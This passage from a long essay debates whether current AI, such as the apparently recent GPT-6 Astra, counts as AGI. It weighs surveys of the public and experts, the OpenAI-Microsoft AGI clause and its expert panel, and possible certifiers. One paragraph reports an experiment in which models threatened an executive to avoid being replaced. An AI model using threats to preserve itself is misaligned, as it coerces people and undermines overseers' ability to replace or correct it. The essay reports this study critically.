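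Conner thinks this conclusion is hasty. He suggests that general intelligence may require forming new goals when a situation changes and pursuing them flexibly. An oracle may give excellent answers without being able to do that.

Choosing an ultimate purpose is different from working out what to do next. The games in ARC-AGI-3 come without instructions, so Astra had to discover each game's goal and then find steps toward it. It did this well, although its developers and testers had given it the overall task of playing. This meets part of Conner's requirement, since the goals within each game were new to the model.

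Another commenter asked whether AI systems have already pursued goals of their own, for example by blackmailing users. In an experiment Anthropic published in 2025, models working for a fictional company sometimes threatened an executive to avoid being replaced, though a third person replied to the commenter that they knew of no such experiments. The experiment shows that an agent may take steps nobody asked for, but the setup was artificial and doesn't show that the models had lasting desires.

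A lack of independent goals matters for a system's placement mainly when the job requires initiative. An employee who never notices that something needs doing is less useful than one who does, and a test of clearly stated tasks won't detect the difference.

### When a workaround counts as an ability

Hendrycks and colleagues think long context windows and document search hide a model's lack of long-term memory without fixing it. A context long enough to hold a whole codebase is expensive to process and can overload the model's attention.

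They think document search also hides a model's inability to reliably recall facts it learned in training. A search tool can find last month's report, but it won't give the model the judgment a person gains from a month on the job. They fear that people who mistake such workarounds for real breadth will misjudge when AGI is coming.

The opposing view is that a substitute that works counts as an ability. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig distinguish between requiring a system to pass a test and requiring it to also be built in a certain way. They reject the second kind of requirement, and think that if passing isn't enough, someone should improve the test. On this view, it doesn't matter whether an assistant remembers a client's name through its weights or through a file of notes.

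This seems right whenever the substitute produces the same results across the whole range of work. Notes are enough for remembering a name, but they are less likely to be enough for a skill. A trainee radiologist who has read 10,000 scans sees things in the next one that a beginner would miss, and giving the beginner a searchable archive of the same scans won't close that gap. A test limited to recalling facts from earlier sessions couldn't distinguish the archive from the experience, so a better test would check whether performance improves with practice.

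Time and cost also matter. On ARC-AGI-3, software that kept a fuller record of each game greatly raised Astra's score and made the runs cheaper, so the usual complaint about cost doesn't apply there. But people finish those games in minutes, so the result doesn't show that the same software would enable a model to complete a six-month project.

Both sides could therefore agree that a scale for rating products should allow any workaround that is part of the product and use tasks long and varied enough that a poor substitute would fail.

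### The comparison with human impairment

People who are blind or have amnesia lack abilities that many definitions of AGI require, yet we don't doubt that they are generally intelligent. David Duffy makes this argument on Daily Nous by comparing language models with patients who have Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder. He doesn't think such deficits rule out general intelligence.

The case of Henry Molaison supports his view. In 1953, surgeons removed part of Molaison's brain to treat his epilepsy. Afterward he could form almost no new memories of facts or events, but his IQ stayed above average. He would have scored close to zero for memory storage on the battery by Hendrycks and colleagues, so he could not have reached the 100% they require for AGI. If Molaison was generally intelligent, a zero for memory doesn't by itself prove that a system lacks general intelligence.

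But Molaison needed other people's care for the rest of his life. He could be intelligent and still be unable to hold most jobs, and the same applies to a language model. The comparison is a good argument against the claim that a system with a missing ability isn't general at any level, but it doesn't support placing that system at the level of a typical adult.

The comparison is also weaker than it looks, because most of these people lost an ability after using it for years. Molaison was 27 when he had the operation and could still draw on memories from before it. Hawking grew up with a healthy body, and he could still see and hear after he lost the use of his muscles. His case shows that someone can stay intelligent without being able to move much, but not that intelligence can develop without any contact with the physical world. People who are blind from birth are a better comparison,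 but they learn about space through touch, hearing and movement, which a model trained only on text can't do.

Human impairments also follow familiar patterns. If a man loses his sight, we can be fairly sure that he still understands jokes and remembers his children's names. Musser notes that brain damage can take away a person's language but leave mathematics and chess intact. Agüera y Arcas says that language and reasoning are not so cleanly separated in language models. So when a model lacks one ability, we can't use what we know about people to guess which others it has. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* distinguishes familiar from strange intelligence and discusses "savant" AI, which is superhuman in some areas and far below people in others.

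The last difference is the number of gaps. A tester can excuse a blind person from the picture questions in an intelligence test and still learn a lot from the rest. Suppose we excuse GPT-5 from the battery's tests of seeing, hearing and storing long-term memories, and from all the working memory tasks that use more than text. It would then score 45 of the remaining 62 points, or 73%. Of the 17 missing points, 7 would be for speed, 4 for made-up facts, 3 for reasoning, 2 for fluency in producing ideas and words, and 1 for knowledge of culture. GPT-5 is no longer a leading model, but its profile shows why excusing a few disabilities isn't enough to make an uneven system equivalent to a well-educated adult.

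## Surveys that ask whether current AI is AGI

Chen and colleagues think current language models are generally intelligent and their critics disagree, but a few essays can't show how many people hold either view. Surveys could, but no probability-sample poll (one that draws people at random from a whole population) or large survey of AI researchers appears to have asked whether current AI is AGI. The nearest results come from online polls of the public in 2023, in which between 21% and 30% of respondents said that AGI already existed.

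### Three polls from 2023

The research company Public First polled people in the UK and the US about when human-level AGI would arrive, and some answered that it already had. Dupont, Wride and colleagues (2023) reported the US results in *What does the public think about AI?*. Sentience Institute's *AI Policy Insights from the AIMS Survey* describes a 2023 supplement to the institute's regular survey of Americans. The entertainment site BroBible reported the answer to the supplement's question about AGI.

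| Poll | Fieldwork | Sample | What AGI meant | Thought it already existed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK, Public First | 8–14 March 2023 | 2,003 adults | Human-level AI | 21% |
| US, Dupont and colleagues | 8–19 March 2023 | 2,052 adults | Human-level AI | 28% or 21% |
| US, Sentience Institute | 2023 | 1,099 adults | AI that can do any task a human can | 30% |

The second row has two figures because Dupont and colleagues give 28% in their summary and 21% in the main text. The passage with the 21% is almost identical to one in the UK report, including the expected arrival date for AGI of 2030–2039, whereas the US summary gives 2023–2029. Someone probably copied the UK paragraph and forgot to change the numbers, so 28% is more likely to be right.

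The sample size reported for the 30% figure is also wrong. BroBible gives it as 3,500, the total for three waves of the survey, but only the 1,099 people in the supplement answered this question.

Public First weighted its samples to match the population on age, gender, region and social grade. Weighting doesn't make a sample random, so respondents may still differ from the population in how they see AI. Sentience Institute's *AIMS Survey 2024* compared a sample from the polling company Ipsos with one from Prolific, a website where people sign up for studies. The Prolific users saw less risk in AI, even after the researchers controlled for demographic differences. They also had more experience with AI.

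Experience with AI could well affect answers about AGI. Morning Consult's *Most of the Public Believes Artificial Intelligence Tools Can Achieve Singularity* reports that about two-thirds of weekly AI users thought existing tools were capable of sentience, compared with just over a third of people who had never used one. An online survey with too many heavy users might therefore overestimate the share of people who think AGI exists.

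The polls are also old. OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, so few of Public First's respondents can have used it.

### What people meant by yes

Many of those who said that AGI existed can't have meant a system that matches people at everything. Dupont and colleagues also asked Americans what AI could already do at a human level. Only 54% chose playing chess, 27% chose making up a funny joke and 15% chose therapy or counseling. If 28% thought human-level AGI existed, then at least 13 of those 28 points, or nearly half, came from people who did not credit AI with matching a human therapist. (The true share may be lower, because Public First notes that people often don't select every option they agree with.)

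Their standards for human intelligence help to explain this. Public First asked what an AI would have to do to be as smart as a human, and people could choose more than one answer:

| Requirement | US | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Hold a conversation with a human | 47% | 46% |
| Be creative | 43% | 44% |
| Discover a new scientific idea | 40% | 37% |
| An AI could never be as smart as a human | 12% | 13% |

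ChatGPT could already hold a conversation, so anyone who cared mainly about that had good reason to call it as smart as a human. But the most common answer in the UK, given by 49%, was that an AI would have to feel emotions. Few of those people would have said ChatGPT qualified, however well it did on tests, since only 5% of the UK sample thought the most advanced AI could feel pain.

Mondaq's *The Hornet Guide To AGI And AI Risk* separates four meanings of AGI that people often treat as one: reasoning, acting effectively in the world, having inner experience, and behaving socially and morally. Its author, a chief executive who also researches AGI, thinks current AI meets the standard for reasoning but has a long way to go in acting on the world. Two people who agree with him on both points could still give opposite answers to a survey asking whether current AI is AGI, if one takes the term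 to mean reasoning and the other takes it to mean acting in the world.

Public forecasts also suggest that a yes does not always reflect a high opinion of AI's abilities. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, the public's forecasts of what AI will be able to do match experts' forecasts only 9% of the time. When they differ, the public expects slower progress in 71% of cases. These forecasts come from different people at a later date, so they don't contradict the 2023 polls. But it would be surprising if a public that expects slower progress than experts do also contained a large group who thought AI had already caught up with humans at every mental task.

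### How the wording changes the answer

A survey's definition of AGI matters more for an uneven system than for an even one. Suppose everyone in a poll believes that AI matches a typical adult at 80 of 100 mental tasks and fails badly at the other 20. They should all say yes if the pollster defines AGI as matching people at most tasks, and no if the definition says "all tasks". A system that was about equally good at everything would get the same answer under both definitions.

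A definition can also include a rule for combining uneven abilities that respondents may not notice. GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence*, an older survey of the public, required machines to be better than the median human at almost all economically relevant tasks. Each task was compared separately, so excellent coding could not make up for poor planning. Respondents estimated the chance that such machines would exist in 10, 20 and 50 years, so they could not answer that the machines already existed.

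Nobody appears to have published an experiment that randomly assigns people different definitions of AGI and then asks them whether current AI meets the definition. The best evidence comes from surveys about the future. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that experts give substantially different answers when a question is framed differently.

A 2023 survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues shows how much the framing of a question can change the answers. Some researchers estimated when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others estimated when every occupation would be fully automatable. The combined forecasts reached a 50% chance in 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations, a gap of 69 years, although the dates should be close because occupations are made up of tasks.

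Wording also affects the public's answers. In the Sentience Institute's 2023 supplement, people expected AGI to arrive sooner than "human-level AI", although many researchers use the terms almost interchangeably. Respondents may have taken "general" to describe a versatile tool and "human-level" to mean able to do everything a person can.

A poll in an online community run by the research firm Gartner shows what happens when each answer comes with its own definition. In paraphrase, the answers were:

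| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Yes: AI has already got there, and people keep moving the line | 18% |
| Almost: today's AI seems general but still lacks something | 45% |
| No: AGI requires autonomy, a body or consciousness | 27% |
| It makes no difference, because current AI is already disruptive enough | 7% |
| The label distracts people from results | 4% |

Someone who thinks current AI isn't AGI because it can't learn from experience has no suitable answer. The only "no" option requires believing something about autonomy, bodies or consciousness, so this person may choose "almost". Likewise, the only "yes" option includes a complaint about moving goalposts.

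The same result could be reported in two opposite ways. "Almost" means not yet, so 72% said that current AI isn't AGI, but 63% said that it was AGI or nearly so. A yes-or-no question would have forced the "almost" group to pick a side, and the share saying yes could have been anywhere from 18% to 63%, even if everyone else answered as before. A scale avoids this, but whoever reports the result still has to decide which points on the scale count as AGI.

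Members of an online community also choose whether to answer a poll, and people with strong views about AGI may be more likely to respond. The 18% is therefore weak evidence about technology professionals in general and no evidence about the public.

Offering a "don't know" option also affects survey results. When Public First asked which animal came closest to the intelligence of the most advanced AI, "don't know" was the most common answer. A human adult came second, chosen by 29% of respondents in the US and 27% in the UK. Without a "don't know" option, many people would have had to guess.

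### Results that answer a different question

The survey that people cite most often in this debate asked how likely it was that scaling up existing AI would produce AGI, not whether current AI is AGI. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, ran it alongside a report by 24 senior researchers. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* (2025) reports that 76% of respondents thought this outcome was "unlikely" or "very unlikely". Of the 475 respondents, 67% worked in academia and 53% were in North America.

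Most of the 76% in the AAAI survey presumably thought that the AI of the time was not AGI, since anyone who thought it was would hardly have said that a larger version was unlikely to be. The other 24% did not necessarily think it was AGI, because they may have expected scaling to succeed later.

The result is also too old to settle whether GPT-6 Astra is AGI, because work on the report ended in spring 2025 and developers have since improved their systems in ways other than making them larger. RTInsights' *New Survey Shows Cautious Optimism for AGI* adds that most respondents cared more about an acceptable balance of risks and benefits than about a race to AGI. This view also concerns what researchers should do rather than what they have built.

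The Forecasting Research Institute came closer in April and May 2026, when it asked its panel of AI experts about AGI. Its demanding definition required AI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming they would, the median year for this agreement was 2050 among the experts and 2047 among a separate group of superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records. Together, the experts' two medians suggest roughly a 40% chance of agreement by 2050.

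The institute's published result is a forecast of when its panel will agree, in a future vote, that AGI exists. An expert who already considers Astra to be AGI might still answer 2040 because she expects her colleagues to disagree until then. Metaculus avoids this problem by settling its AGI questions with fixed criteria, though those criteria are now outdated. The institute could learn more about current AI by having the panel vote now.

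Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Thoughts on artificial general intelligence* has the same limitation. Of the experts canvassed, 45% thought it likely that there would be a scientific consensus by 2040 that AGI had been achieved, 49% thought it unlikely, and 6% didn't know. Since researchers don't agree on a definition of AGI, they could easily fail to reach a consensus even about a very capable system.

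Morning Consult found that 83% of weekly AI users thought current tools were "capable of achieving" AGI. That phrase could mean that the tools have already achieved it or that they might after a few more years of development, so the survey doesn't show how many users held either view. The figure also covers only weekly users, not the whole public.

Some AI surveys don't appear to ask about AGI. Brandt and Segal's *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways* reports no result on it. The Council on Foreign Relations asked these foreign policy experts what AI and its governance would look like in 2035. 46% expected only a few actors to be able to develop the most advanced AI, while 54% expected dozens of states and other groups to be able to.

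YouGov's *Do Americans think AI is smarter than Donald Trump?* compared AI's thinking ability with that of 14 individual people, including the respondents themselves. The astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson was the only one whom more Americans rated above AI than below it. But thinking better than a particular person doesn't make a system general, and respondents may have had different kinds of thinking in mind when judging a politician and an astrophysicist.

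A pollster can assume that AGI does not yet exist. YouGov described AGI as hypothetical when it reported in December 2023 that half of Britons were uncomfortable with the idea of AI with human-level intelligence. Nine months earlier, a fifth of Public First's UK respondents had said that such AI already existed.

### After September 2026

OpenAI's Greg Brockman and Nvidia's Jensen Huang declared in September 2026 that AGI had arrived, which gave pollsters a good reason to ask the public whether it agreed. Pollsters have mostly asked about danger and the speed of development instead. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of respondents were concerned about a potential threat to human survival. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence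 is developing too fast* (Bull, 2026) reported that 64% of Americans told AP-NORC in October that AI was developing too fast.

In November, YouGov asked whether AI would be able to solve math problems that the best human mathematicians can't (*Do you think AI will be able to solve math problems that*, 2026). This question is clearer than one about AGI, but it concerns a single ability in which AI is already unusually strong.

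Pollsters already have the means to run a better poll. In February, Pew Research Center (2026) asked 5,119 US adults from its randomly recruited panel about their use of AI and AI's effects on society. Gallup (2026) found that Americans' attitudes toward AI had become less favorable after improving for two years. Neither result shows how many people think AGI exists, so nobody knows whether the 2023 figures have risen or whether the September announcements changed anyone's mind.

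### What a survey could establish

A good survey could establish how people use the term "AGI" and what they believe about current systems. A government that warns the public about AGI should know, for example, whether a quarter of its audience thinks AGI has existed for years.

Public opinion is much poorer evidence of what a system can do. In 2023, 46% of Dupont and colleagues' respondents did not choose chess as something AI could do at a human level, although Deep Blue had beaten the world chess champion in 1997. If many people are unaware of a famous result after 26 years, we can't use their views to determine the level of a model released last month.

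Experts know more about the systems, but they disagree even about clearly defined milestones. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* describes a 2025 survey in which experts estimated the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a set of famous open questions in mathematics, by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance at 81%, and another quarter put it at 30%. The following year, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to one of these problems. If mathematicians accept it, the less confident group will have been badly wrong about AI's progress, and a vague question won't explain their error.

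When experts say whether a system is AGI, they combine a judgment about its abilities with a choice of definition. Knowledge of AI helps them judge the abilities but gives them no special authority over the definition. The OECD's experts separated the two more clearly by rating AI on nine abilities without giving it an overall level.

A survey could name a specific AI system and ask respondents what it can do. If the survey didn't name one, a person who has used only a free chatbot might not be thinking of the most advanced model. The survey would then give each respondent one of several definitions of AGI at random and ask whether the system meets it. If people agreed about the system's abilities but their verdicts changed with the definition, we would know that they were mostly disagreeing about what "AGI" means. If they gave different verdicts under the same definition, the next step would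 be to test the abilities they disagreed about.

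## Who may certify a system's level: the OpenAI and Microsoft panel and its alternatives

Someone's rights can depend on the certification of an AI system's level, whereas nobody has to act on the result of a survey about AGI. The clearest case in AI is a clause in the contracts between OpenAI and Microsoft, one of OpenAI's largest investors. Under that clause, Microsoft would lose rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI had built AGI.

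### From OpenAI's board to an expert panel

When Microsoft first invested in July 2019, OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them. The 36-page contract became public in 2026 as an exhibit in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. According to *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), the contract defines AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". The wording is almost the same as in OpenAI's 2018 charter.

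OpenAI's nonprofit board had the right to decide when a system met this definition, and VentureBeat reported that any system its six members judged to meet it would fall outside Microsoft's licenses. In late 2023, three of the six were also OpenAI's chief executive, president and chief scientist. By the end of that November, five of the six had left after a dispute over the dismissal of the chief executive, Sam Altman. Microsoft's future rights therefore depended on a small group whose membership could change quickly, at a company that stood to gain from deciding that a system qualified.

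A 2023 agreement reportedly added a financial condition, that AGI would be achieved only when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes this from a report by the news site The Information.

This condition is more concrete than "most economically valuable work", but it measures something else. The figure came from what investors were entitled to, so if OpenAI had promised them twice as much, AGI would have required a system twice as profitable. Using total profit also lets one strength make up for any number of weaknesses. A system that only invented lucrative drugs could pass, while one that could do most jobs might fail because competitors had driven prices down. Because the condition concerned the ability to generate profits,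 someone would still have had to forecast them.

In October 2025, Microsoft (2025) announced that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. As TechRadar put it, OpenAI could no longer declare AGI unilaterally. Several rights depended on the panel's verdict, and the companies replaced these terms six months later:

| | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
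| Microsoft's license to models and products | Through 2032, including models built after AGI | Through 2032, but no longer exclusive |
| Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods | Until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first | Not mentioned in the announcements |
| Access to OpenAI's models for other companies' software | Mainly through Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, until AGI | Through any cloud service |
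| Revenue sharing | Until the panel verified AGI | OpenAI pays through 2030, up to a cap; Microsoft no longer pays |

OpenAI had financial reasons to declare AGI early and Microsoft had reasons to resist, so a neutral panel was a sensible idea. But the announcement left out who would choose the experts, who would pay them, what access they would have to the system, and whether either company could appeal. The panel's job was to verify OpenAI's declaration, so only OpenAI could start the process.

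The announcement didn't include the definition the panel would apply. In February 2026, Microsoft reported a joint statement by the companies that the contractual definition and the process were unchanged, but they didn't repeat the definition. The experts might have had to apply the 2019 wording, the profit threshold or both. Under the 2019 wording, they could have reached opposite verdicts on the same model, depending on the benchmark. GPT-5.2, for example, matched or beat professionals in 71% of comparisons on GDPval but completed 2.5% of projects on the Remote Labor Index.

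### How the clause ended

On 27 April 2026, Microsoft (2026) and OpenAI (2026) published identical new terms, under which OpenAI's payments would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The announcements mention neither AGI nor the panel, but Willison takes the quoted phrase to mean that the AGI clause no longer applies. Exame's *OpenAI e Microsoft enterram contrato para AGI antes mesmo da sua criação* (2026) likewise reports that the new agreement has no panel and doesn't oblige OpenAI to announce AGI.

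The panel appears never to have met. Neither company announced any members, and OpenAI made no formal declaration for them to verify.

The companies had commercial reasons for changing the contract. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*, the immediate trigger was OpenAI's plan to sell its products through Amazon's cloud service, which Microsoft feared might violate the existing contract. The companies replaced a judgment about intelligence with a date and a cap on payments, which Mint's *OpenAI and Microsoft cap revenue-sharing payments at $38 billion* reports as $38 billion.

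Five months later, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that AGI had arrived. Under the October 2025 terms, a formal declaration of AGI would have gone to the panel, with Microsoft's share of OpenAI's revenue at stake. By September 2026, a declaration would not have affected the revenue agreement. Such statements deserve little weight partly because the company no longer has to defend them to anyone.

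### What a certificate normally rests on

The panel's authority would have come from the consent of OpenAI and Microsoft. That is enough to settle a question under their contract, but the panel's verdict would not have bound a regulator, a court in another case or a rival developer. A public certifier needs authority that rests on more than an agreement between two companies.

Aircraft certification is a useful comparison. Before a new type of airliner can enter service in the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve its design by issuing a type certificate. Congress gave the FAA this power. The requirements are public and specific. For example, the structure must withstand, for at least three seconds, 1.5 times the greatest load expected in service, and an airliner with more than 44 seats must allow everyone to get out within 90 seconds. FAA staff can examine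 the design and fly the aircraft. If the agency later revokes a certificate, the holder can appeal to the National Transportation Safety Board and then to a court.

Aircraft type certification uses a floor rule. A design must meet every applicable requirement or provide equivalent safety, so a long range can't make up for a weak wing. The rule is reasonable because decades of accidents and engineering research have shown which failures kill people. There is no comparable record of how a low score for, say, working memory affects an AI system's work, so a floor across ten mental abilities has much less evidence to support it.

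The certificate also applies to a particular design, and the manufacturer needs further approval for major changes. An AI certificate would need the same limit. Certifying a product by name would not establish much about its capabilities, because ChatGPT has run on many models and GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 depended heavily on its harness.

Legal authority doesn't guarantee a good decision. The FAA delegates much of its checking to the manufacturers' own employees. In 2017 it certified Boeing's 737 MAX without fully understanding a flight control system that later contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people. Boeing had not told the agency everything it needed to know about the system. A certifier of AI would have the same problem if developers decided what it could see.

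### Who else could do it

The other candidates each have some of what the FAA has:

| Candidate | Source of authority | Who pays | Access to the system | Who can change the criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Control of the product | The developer | Complete | The developer |
| Benchmark owner, such as ARC Prize | Reputation | Mostly donors | Can run tests but not inspect the model | The benchmark owner |
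| Scholarly society | Standing among researchers | Mostly members and conferences | Usually published results | The society |
| Government institute | A government mandate | Taxpayers | Mostly what developers agree to | The institute or government |
| Hassabis's proposed standards body | Developers' consent at first, compulsion later | Mostly the AI industry | Review up to 30 days before release | The standards body |
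| FAA, for aircraft | Law | Mostly taxes on air travel | Design data and test flights | The FAA, after public comment |

Only the FAA, among those in the table that already exist, has an established legal route for appealing a certification decision.

Developers know their systems best but have the most to gain from a favorable verdict. They can also wait until a system is built to define the level, then choose a definition it meets. The Decoder reports that Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, want to build a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028 and will "define what that means" when the time comes.

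Outsiders can get closer access if a developer invites them. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organizations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Under the terms Zvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the outsiders can study source code, training data and model versions saved during training, and talk to the researchers responsible, depending on the assessment. Apollo's team of six will spend four months checking, among other things, whether training encouraged models to work against their developers' intentions.

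Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but may not request a removal merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from OpenAI employees unless the company formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Zvi welcomes the program but argues that it falls short of Altman's earlier pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees.

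These assessors check safety, not whether a system is AGI, but the terms they work under show what certifying a level could involve. A tester who can see the training data could check whether a company had trained its model on invented games like those in ARC-AGI-3, which nobody can tell from the score.

ARC Prize is more independent of developers but can't look inside their models. It also writes its own rules, and it changed its policy on harnesses between March and September 2026. It had good reasons for the change, and it doesn't claim to certify AGI. But if a contract had depended on its score, the losing party would have wanted to know who could approve such a change.

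A scholarly society has less direct evidence. When the AGI Society compared Astra with proposed tests, it used results from other organizations, including OpenAI itself. A society is better placed to criticize a definition or nominate experts for a panel than to certify a system it hasn't tested.

Government institutes have public money and a public mandate. But the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation test models largely by agreement with developers and concentrate on dangerous abilities. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) had suggested a more powerful international authority, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that could inspect any project above a certain threshold of capability or computing power.

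Under its AI Act, the European Union puts general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" in a legal class that carries extra duties for developers. It presumes that a model belongs in this class if training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, but the developer can argue that its model is an exception. The European Commission can also designate models itself or change the threshold. The amount of computation used in training is a crude guide to ability, but using it avoids having to combine scores, and the law specifies who decides and how a developer can object.

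### Hassabis's "frontier-class" threshold

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a standards body that would classify AI models by their benchmark results. He based the idea on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organization that regulates American brokerage firms under federal oversight. According to NDTV, the AI industry would provide most of the funding and leading technical experts would staff the body. Developers would at first submit their strongest models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Review would become mandatory once the tests had proved reliable.

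Under the proposal's central rule, quoted in Hindustan Times, a model would be "Frontier-class" if it met thresholds on benchmarks that the body chose and regularly updated. The board would include independent experts and representatives of open-source developers. Companies with such models would be "encouraged" to publish technical details, protect their systems against hackers and vet important staff. Altman called the proposal thoughtful.

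The body would identify frontier-class models rather than declare AGI. A frontier-class model would only have to pass certain tests, whereas Hassabis's definition of AGI requires all the cognitive abilities of the brain. This makes the job much easier, because nobody has to agree on the nature of intelligence before asking a company to protect an unusually capable model from theft.

Uneven abilities would still cause trouble, because "meets certain thresholds" doesn't specify how many. Suppose the body used three benchmarks, each with a pass mark of 80, and a model scored 95 in hacking, 50 in biology and 40 in planning. The model would fail whether it had to pass all three or only average 80, since its average is about 62. Yet a company should surely protect a model that good at hacking, so for a safety rule, passing any one benchmark should probably be enough, which is the opposite of a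 floor rule.

Regular updates would help the benchmarks keep up with AI, but they could also move an unchanged model out of the class. A company might then drop precautions even though its model was as dangerous as before. Keeping old thresholds in force for dangerous abilities would prevent this.

Funding from AI developers is less of an objection than it may seem, since FINRA also gets most of its money from the firms it regulates. Credit rating agencies are a better warning, because before the 2008 financial crisis the sellers of mortgage securities could choose which agency to pay for a rating. AI developers couldn't shop around like this if there were a single standards body, but their money could still influence it.

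FINRA also answers to a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, which approves most of its rule changes and hears appeals from firms that FINRA has punished. The body Hassabis proposes would need similar supervision before its reviews became mandatory.

### Auditing a definition before anyone uses it

A certifier can be independent and have full access, yet still reach a poor verdict because the definition is poor. Aguilera Briones' framework, published in June 2026, examines the definition and the certifier together. It rates a definition as low, partial or high on five criteria:

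| Criterion | Question |
|---|---|
| Operationalizability | Could competent people agree on whether a system passed? |
| Generality | Does the definition require breadth that a claimant can't adjust to suit a system? |
| Autonomy | Does it state whether the system must set its own goals? |
| Reference standard | Does it specify which people or other standard the system must match? |
| Stability | Does the same rule give comparable results over time? |

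A separate, unscored audit covers who wrote the definition, who benefits from the verdict, who certifies it, whether outsiders can verify or appeal it, and who may revise the rule. Aguilera Briones also refuses to combine the five ratings, because a total would hide the disagreements that the framework is meant to expose. A financial interest affects whether a definition is fit to be a public standard, even though it doesn't make the definition wrong.

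The author then tried the framework on a strong claim, that current generative AI is AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The verdict depended on the kind of definition:

| What the definition measures | Verdict on the claim |
|---|---|
| Performance on a set of tasks | Certifiable |
| Position on a scale of capabilities | Not certified |
| A profile of human mental abilities | Not certified |
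| Efficiency in learning new skills | Not certified |
| Ability to do economically valuable work | Undecided without evidence that AI can replace labor |
| Nothing, because AGI isn't a yes-or-no matter | No verdict |

Only the performance definition could be used to certify the claim, and it did badly on the five criteria. It got a partial rating for operationalizability but low ratings for generality, autonomy and reference standard. The paper also calls it unstable because a claimant can change the tasks afterward. The economic definition, based on OpenAI's charter, got partial ratings on all five.

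The result follows partly from the claim, which is about performance on unspecified tasks. It is still a useful warning that an announcement of AGI may depend on the most flexible definition available.

One person chose the definitions, rated them and ran the demonstration, so nobody knows whether a second rater would agree. Aguilera Briones acknowledges this and calls for independent tests. The evidence also dates from 2024 and 2025, and Astra's later results on ARC-AGI-3 might change the verdict for learning efficiency if one accepts the more favorable harness.

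The framework's audit questions apply to contractual definitions, although it doesn't rate them on the five criteria. For the October 2025 agreement, OpenAI had written the original definition, and both companies had money at stake. The panel would have provided outside verification, but the companies announced no way to appeal. They could revise the rule together, and did so before anyone used it.

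Governments can inherit a definition in much the same way when they write a company's terms into policy. Aguilera Briones argues that they need "definitional sovereignty", the ability to contest, certify and revise the definitions they import. A national ministry given this job can also serve narrow interests, so it would need to give public reasons for its decisions and have them independently reviewed.

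### Should anyone certify a level?

One answer is that nobody should certify a system's overall level, because real decisions depend on particular abilities. A hospital considering an AI system to read X-rays needs to know how often the system misses a tumor, which it couldn't learn from a certificate of general intelligence. The Decoder reports that Altman has called AGI "not a super useful term". The April 2026 agreement supports this view, since OpenAI and Microsoft divided their revenue without deciding what AGI is.

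Medicine uses both general and specific permissions. An American medical license generally covers all of medicine, but each hospital decides which procedures a doctor may perform there. The general license is useful because doctors have similar training and take similar exams, and because people who are good at one task tend to be good at others. Neither reason applies to language models, so the case for specific permissions is stronger for them than for doctors.

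People already use the term AGI in important documents. OpenAI's mission is to ensure that AGI benefits humanity, and the US defense policy law for 2026 requires the Pentagon to set up a committee to study advanced AI, including AGI. Such documents don't necessarily require anyone to certify that a system is AGI, but a dispute over one could force somebody to interpret the term.

A court can sometimes avoid deciding whether AGI exists. In Musk's lawsuit, which concerned OpenAI's charitable mission, The Information reported that AGI was ever-present but "eluded direct discussion". The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, told the jury that it wasn't a technical case and that the question was whether OpenAI had breached a charitable trust. A court asked to enforce the old Microsoft clause would have had more difficulty avoiding that question, because the companies' rights depended directly on whether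 AGI existed.

New limits on AI could create the same need. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, from November 2026, calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. To enforce such a limit, someone would have to compare a system with people, even if the rule didn't use the term "AGI". For most purposes, it is better to write the rule in terms of particular abilities, such as hacking, and let the certifier test those.

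If a contract needs a general level, the parties should agree on the tests, the comparison group, the rule for combining results and the appeal process before they know the system's scores. The certificate should name the exact version and harness and should expire when either changes substantially. OpenAI and Microsoft announced in October 2025 that independent experts would have to verify a declaration, but they announced none of these details.
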